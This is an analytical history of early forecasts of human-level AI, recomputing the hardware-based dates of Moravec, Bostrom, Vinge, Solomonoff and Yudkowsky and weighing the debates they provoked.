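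As Villa's objection shows, Moravec priced the first intelligent machine by the labour of the one person it could replace, although the knowledge of how to build it might be worth much more. Moravec's paper contains part of the answer. He expected manufacturers to train robots on computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the one inside each robot, and then to copy the result into every machine they sold. If price rises in proportion to power, the training computer will cost about $1 million by the time the robot's computer costs $1,000, and a company can spread that cost over all its sales.

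### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec also had to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long if machine ability grows with computing power. Computers in general had, after all, become about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990. He argued that AI researchers got almost none of this gain because their budgets per machine shrank as fast as computing got cheaper.

In the early 1960s, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, AI laboratories got some of the largest computers of the day with US defence money, each running at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Military funding fell sharply after the Vietnam War, and for most of the 1970s the laboratories used Digital Equipment's PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought Digital's VAX, which provided 1 MIPS for $100,000, and by the middle of the decade individual researchers had Sun-3 workstations, which provided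 it for $10,000. In 1990 a low-end personal computer ran at the same speed and sold for $1,000. There was little to gain from buying anything cheaper, so later machines got faster instead. The power available to a typical AI program reached 30 MIPS by 1994, 500 by 1998 and 1,000 by 2000, which is ten doublings in ten years.

Research in several fields then started to succeed. Moravec listed programs that read text, recognized speech and translated languages, and robots that drove across the country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to resolve for sixty years. The run took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

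In robot vision, his own field, he matched abilities to speeds:

| Speed | What robot vision could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as smart bombs and cruise missiles do |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find objects in clutter |

The last level is extrapolated from programs that took about an hour to do the task at 10 MIPS and would take under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS.

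Speech recognition and reading followed a similar course. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university, demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognized speech from any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. Programs for reading printed text began to work well in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS. At that speed, programmers had to design the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

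These histories fit the claim that ability grows with hardware, but AI also gained new algorithms, more data and, eventually, more money in the 1990s. Computer chess is a better test because chess programs ran on supercomputers throughout the years when other AI researchers had 1 MIPS. Computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess advanced steadily while the rest of AI stalled, as we would expect if hardware was the bottleneck. The best programs went from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700, the level of a world champion, in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Moravec also credited a handful of good ideas and growing libraries of openings and endings.

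### Deep Blue as a yardstick

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Moravec used the result as a second check on his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second with 256 special-purpose chips; its general-purpose processors supplied only about 1,000 MIPS. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed. This was about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He argued that the best human player could plausibly apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and that the near-even match therefore supported the retina estimate.

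This check is too loose to support much. Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency at chess, and if the retina calculation had come out ten times as high, an efficiency of 1/300 would have sounded just as plausible. The match does not exclude a lower figure either. Neuron counts give a brain-to-retina ratio of 1,000, which puts the brain at 1 million MIPS, a third of Deep Blue. A brain could have matched Deep Blue with much less computing, because Deep Blue won by examining an enormous number of positions, most of them useless. The match did show that fast hardware with little else could beat the best human at one intellectual task. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, pointed out that chess is relatively simple. Go was already much harder to program, and everyday thinking harder still.

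### Computing or knowledge as the bottleneck

Hanson wrote that the paper had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI, but he thought Moravec had not addressed two obvious objections. One concerned whose computer speed drives progress. If it is the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it is the speed of the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show that nobody in the field had a fast computer before 1990, but Hanson recalled that some had used Connection Machines.

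Moravec replied that several AI laboratories had received CM-2 Connection Machines, with 4,096 small processors, and had hardly used them. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot mapping program on one. The processors lost so much time communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation gave him 20. Taking the equipment of 99 percent of the laboratories and giving it to the rest would have put those few about seven years ahead, but he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic even that would have been worthwhile, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers still leaves each with ten times as much.

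Moravec then offered a small model in which a researcher and a standard computer each cost $100,000 a year. The computer runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, computing per dollar doubles every year, and AI requires 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers | Computer budget for each, per year | Year in which AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

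The figures are based on redistributing only the computer budget. If the funder also spent the saved salaries on computers, each of the last three dates would move up by as much as another year. Dismissing 99 percent of the researchers would therefore save six or seven years, but only if the remaining ten could make every discovery the thousand would have made, and in less time. Moravec doubted that they could, because he thought of AI research as trial and error, like evolution, in which luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets."

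The model assumes that the software is always ready in the year the hardware arrives, so the delay *L* between hardware and intelligence is zero in every row. Hanson was questioning that assumption. He replied that a complete model would include how many trials the work requires, what each one costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and computers. He added that if unlimited numbers of researchers could work without getting in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of them on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

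His other, more fundamental objection was to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech, handwriting and chess because they expected slow computers to limit progress there. They chose problems that they thought depended on how much knowledge a program had. If they were right, Moravec's examples came from the fields where hardware was bound to matter most, and they don't show that ability follows hardware elsewhere. Duch used the Fifth Generation project to make a similar point. This Japanese programme of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but it had produced little. He wrote that speed was necessary, but so was a way to represent common sense, time and space.

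Moravec replied that the founders of the field had made a giant mistake in trying to achieve intelligence by copying only conscious thought. He thought most human competence was unconscious and required both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether that knowledge would be acquired as quickly as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vastly more powerful computers, but he maintained that computing power was what limited the pace of progress at the time. He pointed out to Duch that a mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a human's and nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, whereas AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak.

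Moravec's paper contained a better answer to Hanson than the one he gave. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs for reading text stopped relying on hand-built detectors and began to learn from examples. Where a program can learn this way, its knowledge also depends on computing power, so Hanson's two kinds of field become less distinct. But learning also requires examples, and Moravec had no trend for how fast people would collect them. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply them.

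### Moravec's forecasts from 1974 to 2004

The 1998 figure was at least the third that Moravec had published or circulated. Moravec (2004) recounts the changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. For his first estimate, written up in 1974, he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10<sup>12</sup> ops. He thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer of that power in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

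His essay from the time, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), was more optimistic about the price. He calculated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow, partly by using an early version of the retina comparison. He assumed that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to a million-point image each second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. A million small computers would therefore match a person, and in 1976 each cost about $1,000. The price of an electronic component had been falling tenfold every five years, but he expected the trend to accelerate, as he did again in 1997. With cheap microprocessors, he thought, the price would fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so a million dollars would buy human equivalence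 by 1986. By his later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million such machines would have cost a billion dollars.

Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with him. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and thought that existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. As a test, he proposed that Moravec demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture. By Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to do everything the visual system does to one image, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed was all that was missing, he should have been able to pass the test.

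The test works against the claim that fast hardware is enough, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that slow hardware delays the discovery of the right program. Moravec (1978) illustrated this weaker claim in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* with his own work on a robot vehicle. His program needed several minutes of computing for each camera image, and he could often judge a change only after tens of images, so one experiment took hours. Ideas that slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100 would have taken days or weeks to try, so he couldn't reasonably try them. McCarthy himself granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

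By the end of the 1970s Moravec had given up on an Apollo project and hoped instead for a supercomputer in about 20 years, if AI received as much effort as nuclear weapons research. In the mid-1980s he gave up on that too and began writing *Mind Children* (1988), for which he worked out the retina comparison properly. He put the retina at a billion operations a second, about the power of a Cray 2 supercomputer. He then multiplied this by 10,000, the ratio of the brain's neuron count to the retina's, to get ten trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) for the brain. *The Universal Robot* repeats these figures. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate for the brain rose tenfold to 10<sup>14</sup>.

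In 2004 Moravec remembered the 1988 book as forecasting ten trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The book had said that, if the rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Moravec's 1998 forecast, which kept a date of about 2030, required a hundred times more computing power per dollar than the version he remembered (ten times the power at a tenth of the price), but only ten times more than the version in the book. He said he could keep the date because the price of computing had fallen faster in the 1990s than before.

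The 1988 forecast for supercomputers came true early. Moravec reported in 2004 that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion operations per second. As he had predicted in 1998, nobody used the machine to imitate a brain, and by then he had raised his estimate of the computing power that would require.

Moravec gave separate dates for machine intelligence, and they varied more than his dates for the hardware. Kirkus Reviews quoted the opening of the 1988 book: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." That meant by 2038, eight years after his date for the $1,000 computer. A section of the same book was headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", and readers later argued over which of these he had predicted. In the 1998 paper, he compared advancing computers to a flood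 that would cover the highest peaks of human ability within another half century, almost 20 years after the hardware would reach people's homes. But in his reply to Villa that April, he spoke of AI around 2020, earlier than some of his dates for the hardware.

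## Nick Bostrom's dates for brain-scale supercomputers

Moravec forecast when a $1,000 computer would match a brain, because he thought nobody would buy a bigger computer for AI. In late 1997 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, asked when the world's largest supercomputer would match one. The largest supercomputers are decades ahead of home computers, so Bostrom's dates start much earlier. He used them in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* to argue for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

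### Two bounds for the brain

Bostrom got his upper bound by counting the signals that pass between neurons:

- 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5,000 synapses each make 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses.
- If each synapse carries 100 signals a second, the brain handles 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> signals a second.
- At 5 bits a signal, that is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits a second.

Bostrom counted each bit as one operation and rounded the result to 10<sup>17</sup> ops. This was his upper bound, for a program that simulates every neuron. His lower bound, for a program that imitates blocks of about 1,000 neurons at a time, was Moravec's retina figure of 10<sup>14</sup> ops. He thought the true value could not be much above 10<sup>17</sup> but might be far below it, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

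The figure of 100 signals a second now looks much too high. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates an average of about 0.29 a second, and probably less than 1.82, based on the brain's energy use, though it calls the calculation very rough. With those rates, Bostrom's multiplication gives between 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. He had conceded that his inputs were probably too high.

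But one operation per bit may be too few. In a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg estimated that a simulation of simple spiking neurons would need 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, and one that follows the electrical state of each part of a neuron would need 10<sup>22</sup>. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* (2020), Carlsmith, who had consulted more than 30 experts, thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, which is only ten times Bostrom's lower bound.

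### The dates recomputed

Bostrom's starting point in December 1997 was ASCI Red, at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> ops. TOP500's *ASCI Red* gives a measured speed of 1.34 trillion FLOP/s and a theoretical peak of 1.83 trillion. Using either number instead would move his dates by less than half a year. From his starting point, speed must increase 67-fold to reach 10<sup>14</sup> ops and 67,000-fold to reach 10<sup>17</sup>.

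| Power needed (ops) | Doublings | At 12 months | At 18 months | At 24 months | Bostrom's dates (12 and 18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> (unrounded) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2032 | |

Bostrom's published dates are up to two years later than the rounded bounds imply. He didn't show his working, but he probably used the unrounded product for the upper bound, which gives 2015 and 2024. His 2008 date for the lower bound fits if he counted whole doublings. Six doublings bring 1.5 trillion to 96 trillion, just short of that bound, and at 18 months per doubling, the seventh falls in mid-2008.

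Assuming a two-year doubling makes a much larger difference, moving the lower bound to 2010 and the upper bound to about 2030. Bostrom left this interval out, although Moore gave it in the same year.

All these dates are for the fastest computer in the world. Bostrom allowed up to another decade before researchers in general AI would have one as fast, depending on their funding. Adding ten years to his latest date, 2024, gives 2034, so even his slowest case only just misses the first third of the century. If computing power doubles every two years, the same calculation gives 2040.

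### Where Bostrom stopped trusting the trend

Bostrom was sure that the doubling must end eventually. Physics limits how much information a given volume and amount of energy can hold (the Bekenstein bound), and even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain volume only with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually outpaces.

He expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its limit much sooner, in about 2007. This worried him less, because computing had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits without interrupting the trend. He listed possible successors, including printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light, stacking circuits in layers, and replacing silicon with gallium arsenide. The brain also does many things at once, so a simulation could run on many moderately fast processors.

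Bostrom's fifteen-year limit on the predictive power of Moore's law ends in 2012. The date for the lower bound falls within that period even with a two-year doubling time. The dates for the upper bound, 2015 and 2024, fall outside it, so by his own rule he needed evidence about what was physically feasible to support them. He listed promising technologies but admitted that such studies show at best what people could build, not when they will. In his conclusion he wrote that there was "no direct reason" to expect the law to fail after fifteen years, which is weaker support than he had for the early dates.

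Bostrom preferred to read Moore's law as growth in computing per dollar, and in a postscript of August 2000 he suggested holding the budget at, say, $100 million. But he had calculated his dates from the record machine and from doubling times for processor speed. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that computing per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers, or doubling times of about 13 and 23 months. They had few supercomputer prices and calibrated the faster trend on a single machine. The slower trend, based on many more prices, would have put the bounds at about 2010 and 2029.

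### Software from the principles of the brain

Bostrom proposed giving a machine the brain's learning rules and a suitable starting structure, then letting it learn from people as a child does. It could gain experience through cameras, microphones and robot limbs. He did not expect anyone to write an intelligent program by hand, and he mentioned CYC, an encyclopedia of facts and rules that a team had been typing in for over a decade, as the kind of project that would not convince a sceptic.

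For the learning rules, he doubted that backpropagation would do. This method trains an artificial neural network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, combined with learning from reward. He guessed that the brain uses perhaps two or three rules, and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them. (Backpropagation did scale in the end, and it trains the large neural networks of the 2020s.)

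He worried more about the starting structure. If each human ability depended on its own inborn circuit, researchers would have to work out an enormous amount of detail before a simulation could learn anything. He gave three reasons to think that human abilities do not each depend on a separate inborn circuit.

Bostrom cited the plasticity of the cortex, the ability of one part to take over the work of another. Experimenters had rerouted the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which then developed sensitivity to visual features. People blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. He also argued from uniformity, since the layers, cell types and connections of the cortex look much alike across regions and even across species. And the human cortex outgrew that of other apes in too short a time for evolution to have built much specific knowledge into the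 new tissue.

Whales and dolphins complicate Bostrom's argument, because many have larger cortices than people but no abstract language. Bostrom suggested that a simple difference could explain this, such as an inborn human drive to learn abstract relationships. That is possible, but then a simulation could have a cortex of the right size and the right learning rules and still lack a small feature that abstract language requires.

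Neuroscientists have since questioned the evidence on plasticity. The rewired ferrets could see, but *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* recounts that their vision was degraded and they were worse at telling stimuli apart. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, re-examined many of the classic studies and found empirical, methodological and conceptual problems. According to *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, a 2026 review, some critics accept that a region has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a new computation on it, and passes on a result that the rest of the brain uses. They argue that the studies of blind people don't establish all of this, because blindness may merely strengthen connections that sighted people also have. The dispute is unresolved, but if the critics are right, the inborn structure of the cortex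 matters more than Bostrom thought, and neuroscience has more to find out.

### How much depends on the "wild guess"

Bostrom concluded from these arguments that the amount of neuroscience needed might be quite small. He estimated that obtaining it would take fifteen years, which he called a wild guess. Bostrom (1997) gave the same guess in the 10 December version, with a shorter argument, so the added evidence did not change the number. His only support for the number was that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years before and had come a long way.

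A brain-like AI needs both the machine and the knowledge, so it arrives on the later of the two dates. With the lower bound on the computing power needed, the machine exists by 2008 and the knowledge by 2012, so the wild guess about the knowledge sets the date unless researchers have to wait longer for access to the machine. With the upper bound, the hardware comes later and sets the date. Bostrom's conclusion about the first third of the century still holds if the neuroscience takes thirty years instead of fifteen, but it fails if the neuroscience takes forty, no matter how fast the computers are. Most of the paper's precision is in its hardware estimates, which could not settle the question by themselves.

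The hardware figure also depends on neuroscience. For 10<sup>14</sup> ops to be enough, researchers must know how to replace 1,000 neurons with something that does the same job but needs much less computation. Bostrom said they might know this by 2004 to 2008 and referred readers to his section on software, where the estimate is 2012. He also conceded that researchers might learn this only by studying a complete simulated brain. In that case, the first brain-like AI would need computing power near the upper bound, and the lower bound would apply only to later ones.

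His dates also allow no time for the machine to learn. A machine that runs at the speed of a brain and learns as a child does would presumably take years to reach adult ability, unless its builders had a faster machine or a more efficient way to teach it.

Bostrom thought the last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, would be short. Even without better software, new hardware would double the machine's thinking speed in 18 months and double it again in the next 18. Machines could copy skills from one another instead of each learning them separately, and funding would rise once AI was clearly worth the money. This step also depends on processor speed continuing to double, well beyond the fifteen years for which he trusted it to.

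### Blue Gene/L passes the lower bound

IBM's Blue Gene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, passed the lower bound of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s near the early end of Bostrom's range of dates. TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007* gives its measured speed as 70.7 trillion FLOP/s in November 2004, 136.8 trillion in June 2005 and 280.6 trillion that November. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described the machine as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which is what Moravec's estimate implies.

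From November 1997 to November 2005, the record speed doubled about every twelve and a half months, close to Bostrom's fast assumption. But about half of the doublings came from adding processors, since Blue Gene/L had 131,072 and ASCI Red had 9,152. The speed of each processor doubled only about every 25 months. With a fixed number of processors, the record would have passed the lower bound around 2010. Even with the added processors, Blue Gene/L was much slower than planned. In his postscript of 2000, Bostrom had taken IBM's plan for a Blue Gene of over 10<sup>15</sup> ops by about 2005 as a sign that hardware was ahead of schedule.

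In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom wrote that supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> ops for the brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. Unless the brain needs more than 10<sup>14</sup> ops, this rules out the strongest form of the doubling argument, in which intelligence appears as soon as the hardware does. It doesn't refute Bostrom's own forecast, since he did not expect the neuroscience until 2012. He also knew that AI researchers would not have the record machine, and Blue Gene/L did belong to the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons.

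Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, described a simulation on a smaller Blue Gene/L, whose 32,768 processors had a combined speed of 92 trillion FLOP/s, almost exactly Moravec's figure for a human brain. The simulation had 55 million simplified neurons, about as many as a rat's cortex, and took nine seconds to simulate one second when the neurons fired once a second on average. The human cortex has about 400 times as many neurons. Scaling up to simulate that many in real time gives 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, very near Bostrom's unrounded upper bound.

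So a machine at the lower bound could not simulate a human cortex neuron by neuron, and nobody knew another way to make it do what a cortex does. More speed would not have solved the problem either, because Modha's group had connected its neurons in a random pattern rather than copying a rat's actual wiring. Asked whether the result was a rat brain, Modha said no. The events of 2005 don't refute the claim that enough hardware can run a mind once someone has the program, but they do count against the idea that enough hardware will by itself soon lead someone to the program.

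### The postscript of 2008

In March 2008 Bostrom added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. He explained that he had deliberately chosen the word "case", which was already in the paper in December 1997, and that one could also make a case against. The original conclusion was also more tentative than its dates alone suggest. Bostrom wrote that it seemed "likely" that the hardware would exist by 2025, but only "not implausible" that the principles of the brain would be well enough known within fifteen years.

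Bostrom's later writing gave later dates. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) summarises his 2000 essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, as arguing that the prospect of human-level AI before 2050 should be taken seriously. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he relied on surveys of experts to estimate a fairly sizeable chance of human-level AI by mid-century.

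## Vinge and Yudkowsky: what happens to the doubling when machines do the research

Bostrom expected a human-level AI to go on doubling in speed every 18 months. But a human-level machine could itself do research on computers, and it would do more of it each year as it became faster. The second doubling should then take less time than the first, and the third less again. This claim, called research feedback here, goes beyond the four premises because it concerns the doubling time after machine intelligence arrives. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, wrote equations for it in 1985. Vinge made the claim in words in 1993, and Yudkowsky put numbers to it in an essay first published in 1996.

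### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He named four ways it could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware. Vinge based his thirty-year forecast on hardware's steady improvement over the previous decades, or "largely" on it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the version he presented at a NASA symposium that March.

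Vinge gave no figure for the brain and no doubling time, so nobody can recompute his dates as they can Moravec's or Bostrom's. The closest he came to a calculation was his account of a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines, maker of the Connection Machine. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believe, which could leave the computers ten orders of magnitude short. If computing power doubles every 12 to 24 months, closing a thousandfold gap takes 10 to 20 years, and closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude takes 33 to 66.

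The majority's range is almost the same as Vinge's, though he did not say he took his dates from it. The range fits badly with his belief that writing the software would involve many false starts, and that the first self-aware machines would therefore need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware matches the brain in 2032 and the software needs ten times that computing power, the first self-aware machine arrives between 2035 and 2039, well after the end of his range.

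Vinge compared the speed-up that would follow to people's advantage over animals. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A machine that ran such simulations much faster still would again shorten the time between advances, including the time to build its own successor. Vinge credited the core idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

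Vinge also thought that continued hardware progress depended on machine intelligence. If machines never became intelligent, he expected hardware performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvements required. He therefore did not take the hardware trend for granted when estimating when AI would arrive. Processor speeds did begin to level off in the mid-2000s, but mainly because the chips had become too hot.

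### Solomonoff's equations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) asked how quickly computing would improve once people could buy artificial computer scientists. In his model, *c* is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and when it equals 1, a year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price.

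- Spending adds researchers, and it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper: d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*.
- Computing per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers: d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. Solomonoff assumed that people alone double it every four years, so *A* = (ln 2)/4, or 0.173.
- Together these give *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/(2*R*), and therefore d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2.

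Here *c* eventually grows in proportion to the square of its size, so it becomes infinite at a definite time, whereas a quantity that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially and always remains finite. Solomonoff put that time at 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Spending matters surprisingly little, since a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long.

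To estimate dates, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so matching a community of ten thousand computer scientists would have cost $100 billion. If computing power per dollar doubled every four years, that cost would fall to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to *R* = 0.1, and the infinity would come about 11 years later, around 2036.

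Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to occur. He wrote that such results usually mean that the equations stop being valid somewhere before that point, and he thought they would most likely fail in their assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But that growth depends on his equations holding almost until the infinity, where they must fail. With *R* = 0.1, the community has grown only tenfold after nearly ten years, and it reaches a hundredfold about six weeks before the infinity. By then computing per dollar must have improved 8,700 times, or thirteen doublings, which would take people alone 52 years.

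He thought the critical bottleneck to starting all this was a general theory of problem solving, not hardware, and that finding the theory could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

### Two years, one year, six months

In November 1996, Yudkowsky announced an essay in a mailing list message titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He revised it several times, and he opens *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) by asking what happens to the doubling of computing speeds when AIs do the research.

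Yudkowsky argues that computing speed doubles every two years because people work on it during those years, so it is more accurate to say that it doubles every two years of work. If machines do the work and run twice as fast, they finish two years of work in one calendar year. The first doubling after machines reach human level therefore takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so the speed would be infinite after four years.

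This version assumes that the researchers run at a constant speed until each doubling is complete and then all move to the new hardware. If they move to faster hardware continuously, the calculation becomes a differential equation. Let *s* be the speed of the machines, with *s* = 1 at human level:

- Speed doubles in two years of work, so in each year of work it grows at a rate *k* = (ln 2)/2, or 0.347.
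- A machine of speed *s* does *s* years of work in a calendar year.
- Growth per calendar year is therefore *ks* × *s*, so d*s*/d*t* = *ks*<sup>2</sup>.
- The solution is *s* = 1/(1 − *kt*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/*k*, or about 2.9 years.

The continuous version is faster because the researchers benefit from each improvement before the doubling is complete. The first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of two, and every later one is shorter by the same proportion, so the total falls from four years to 2.9. Real laboratories replace their computers from time to time, so they fall between the two versions.

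| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Time taken, in steps | Time taken, continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times human | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 2nd | 4 times | 1 year | 8.7 months |
| 4th | 16 times | 3 months | 66 days |
| 7th | 128 times | 11 days | 8 days |
| 10th | about 1,000 times | 34 hours | 25 hours |
| 20th | about a million times | 2 minutes | 87 seconds |

The later rows are absurd if each doubling involves designing a chip, equipping a factory and making the product. By the seventh, the machines would have to do all of this in less than two weeks.

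Papworth (2005), in the October blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the essay's claim that current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power "match in: 2021." It is uncertain whether the 1996 version included this date, because Yudkowsky had revised the text by the time Papworth quoted it, and his 1996 announcement gives no year. The quoted passage doesn't include the numbers behind the date, but 2021 is only a year before the fastest supercomputer would reach Bostrom's upper bound of 10<sup>17</sup> ops, assuming an 18-month doubling time.

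Those three inputs can give only the year when hardware matches the brain. If machines had begun doing the research in that year, the series would have ended in 2025. It did not, but this is evidence only against the assumption that human-level machines would arrive at the same time as the hardware, and it doesn't show how such machines would affect the doubling time.

### Do faster computers speed up research?

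The early objections to Vinge concerned the link between computing speed and progress. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about his paper for two weeks in September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped for radical technological change. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously from a hundred thousand years ago until roughly the last century, even though human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Computers had then become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

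Hal Finney replied that computers might still supply too little of the world's total thinking to make a difference. If their combined power kept growing, he argued, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades and later become thousands and then millions of times greater. With equally good methods, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by similar factors. Hanson answered that even so, total computing power would double only about every two years at its present growth rate, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He added that people had always had many more ideas than they could put into practice.

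Hanson's reply on growth rates leaves out the feedback, since he kept computing power growing as before, at the rate that machine researchers are supposed to change. His historical point is harder to dismiss, because the chip designers of 1998 had computers hundreds of times as fast as those of the late 1970s, yet Moore was still describing a doubling every two years.

Vinge did not defend a particular rate. He reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. Asked to bet, he ranked a very rapid takeoff first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people might never get beyond conventional software engineering or learn to manage complexity. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge had strong opinions about timing but was unwilling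 to elaborate on or defend them.

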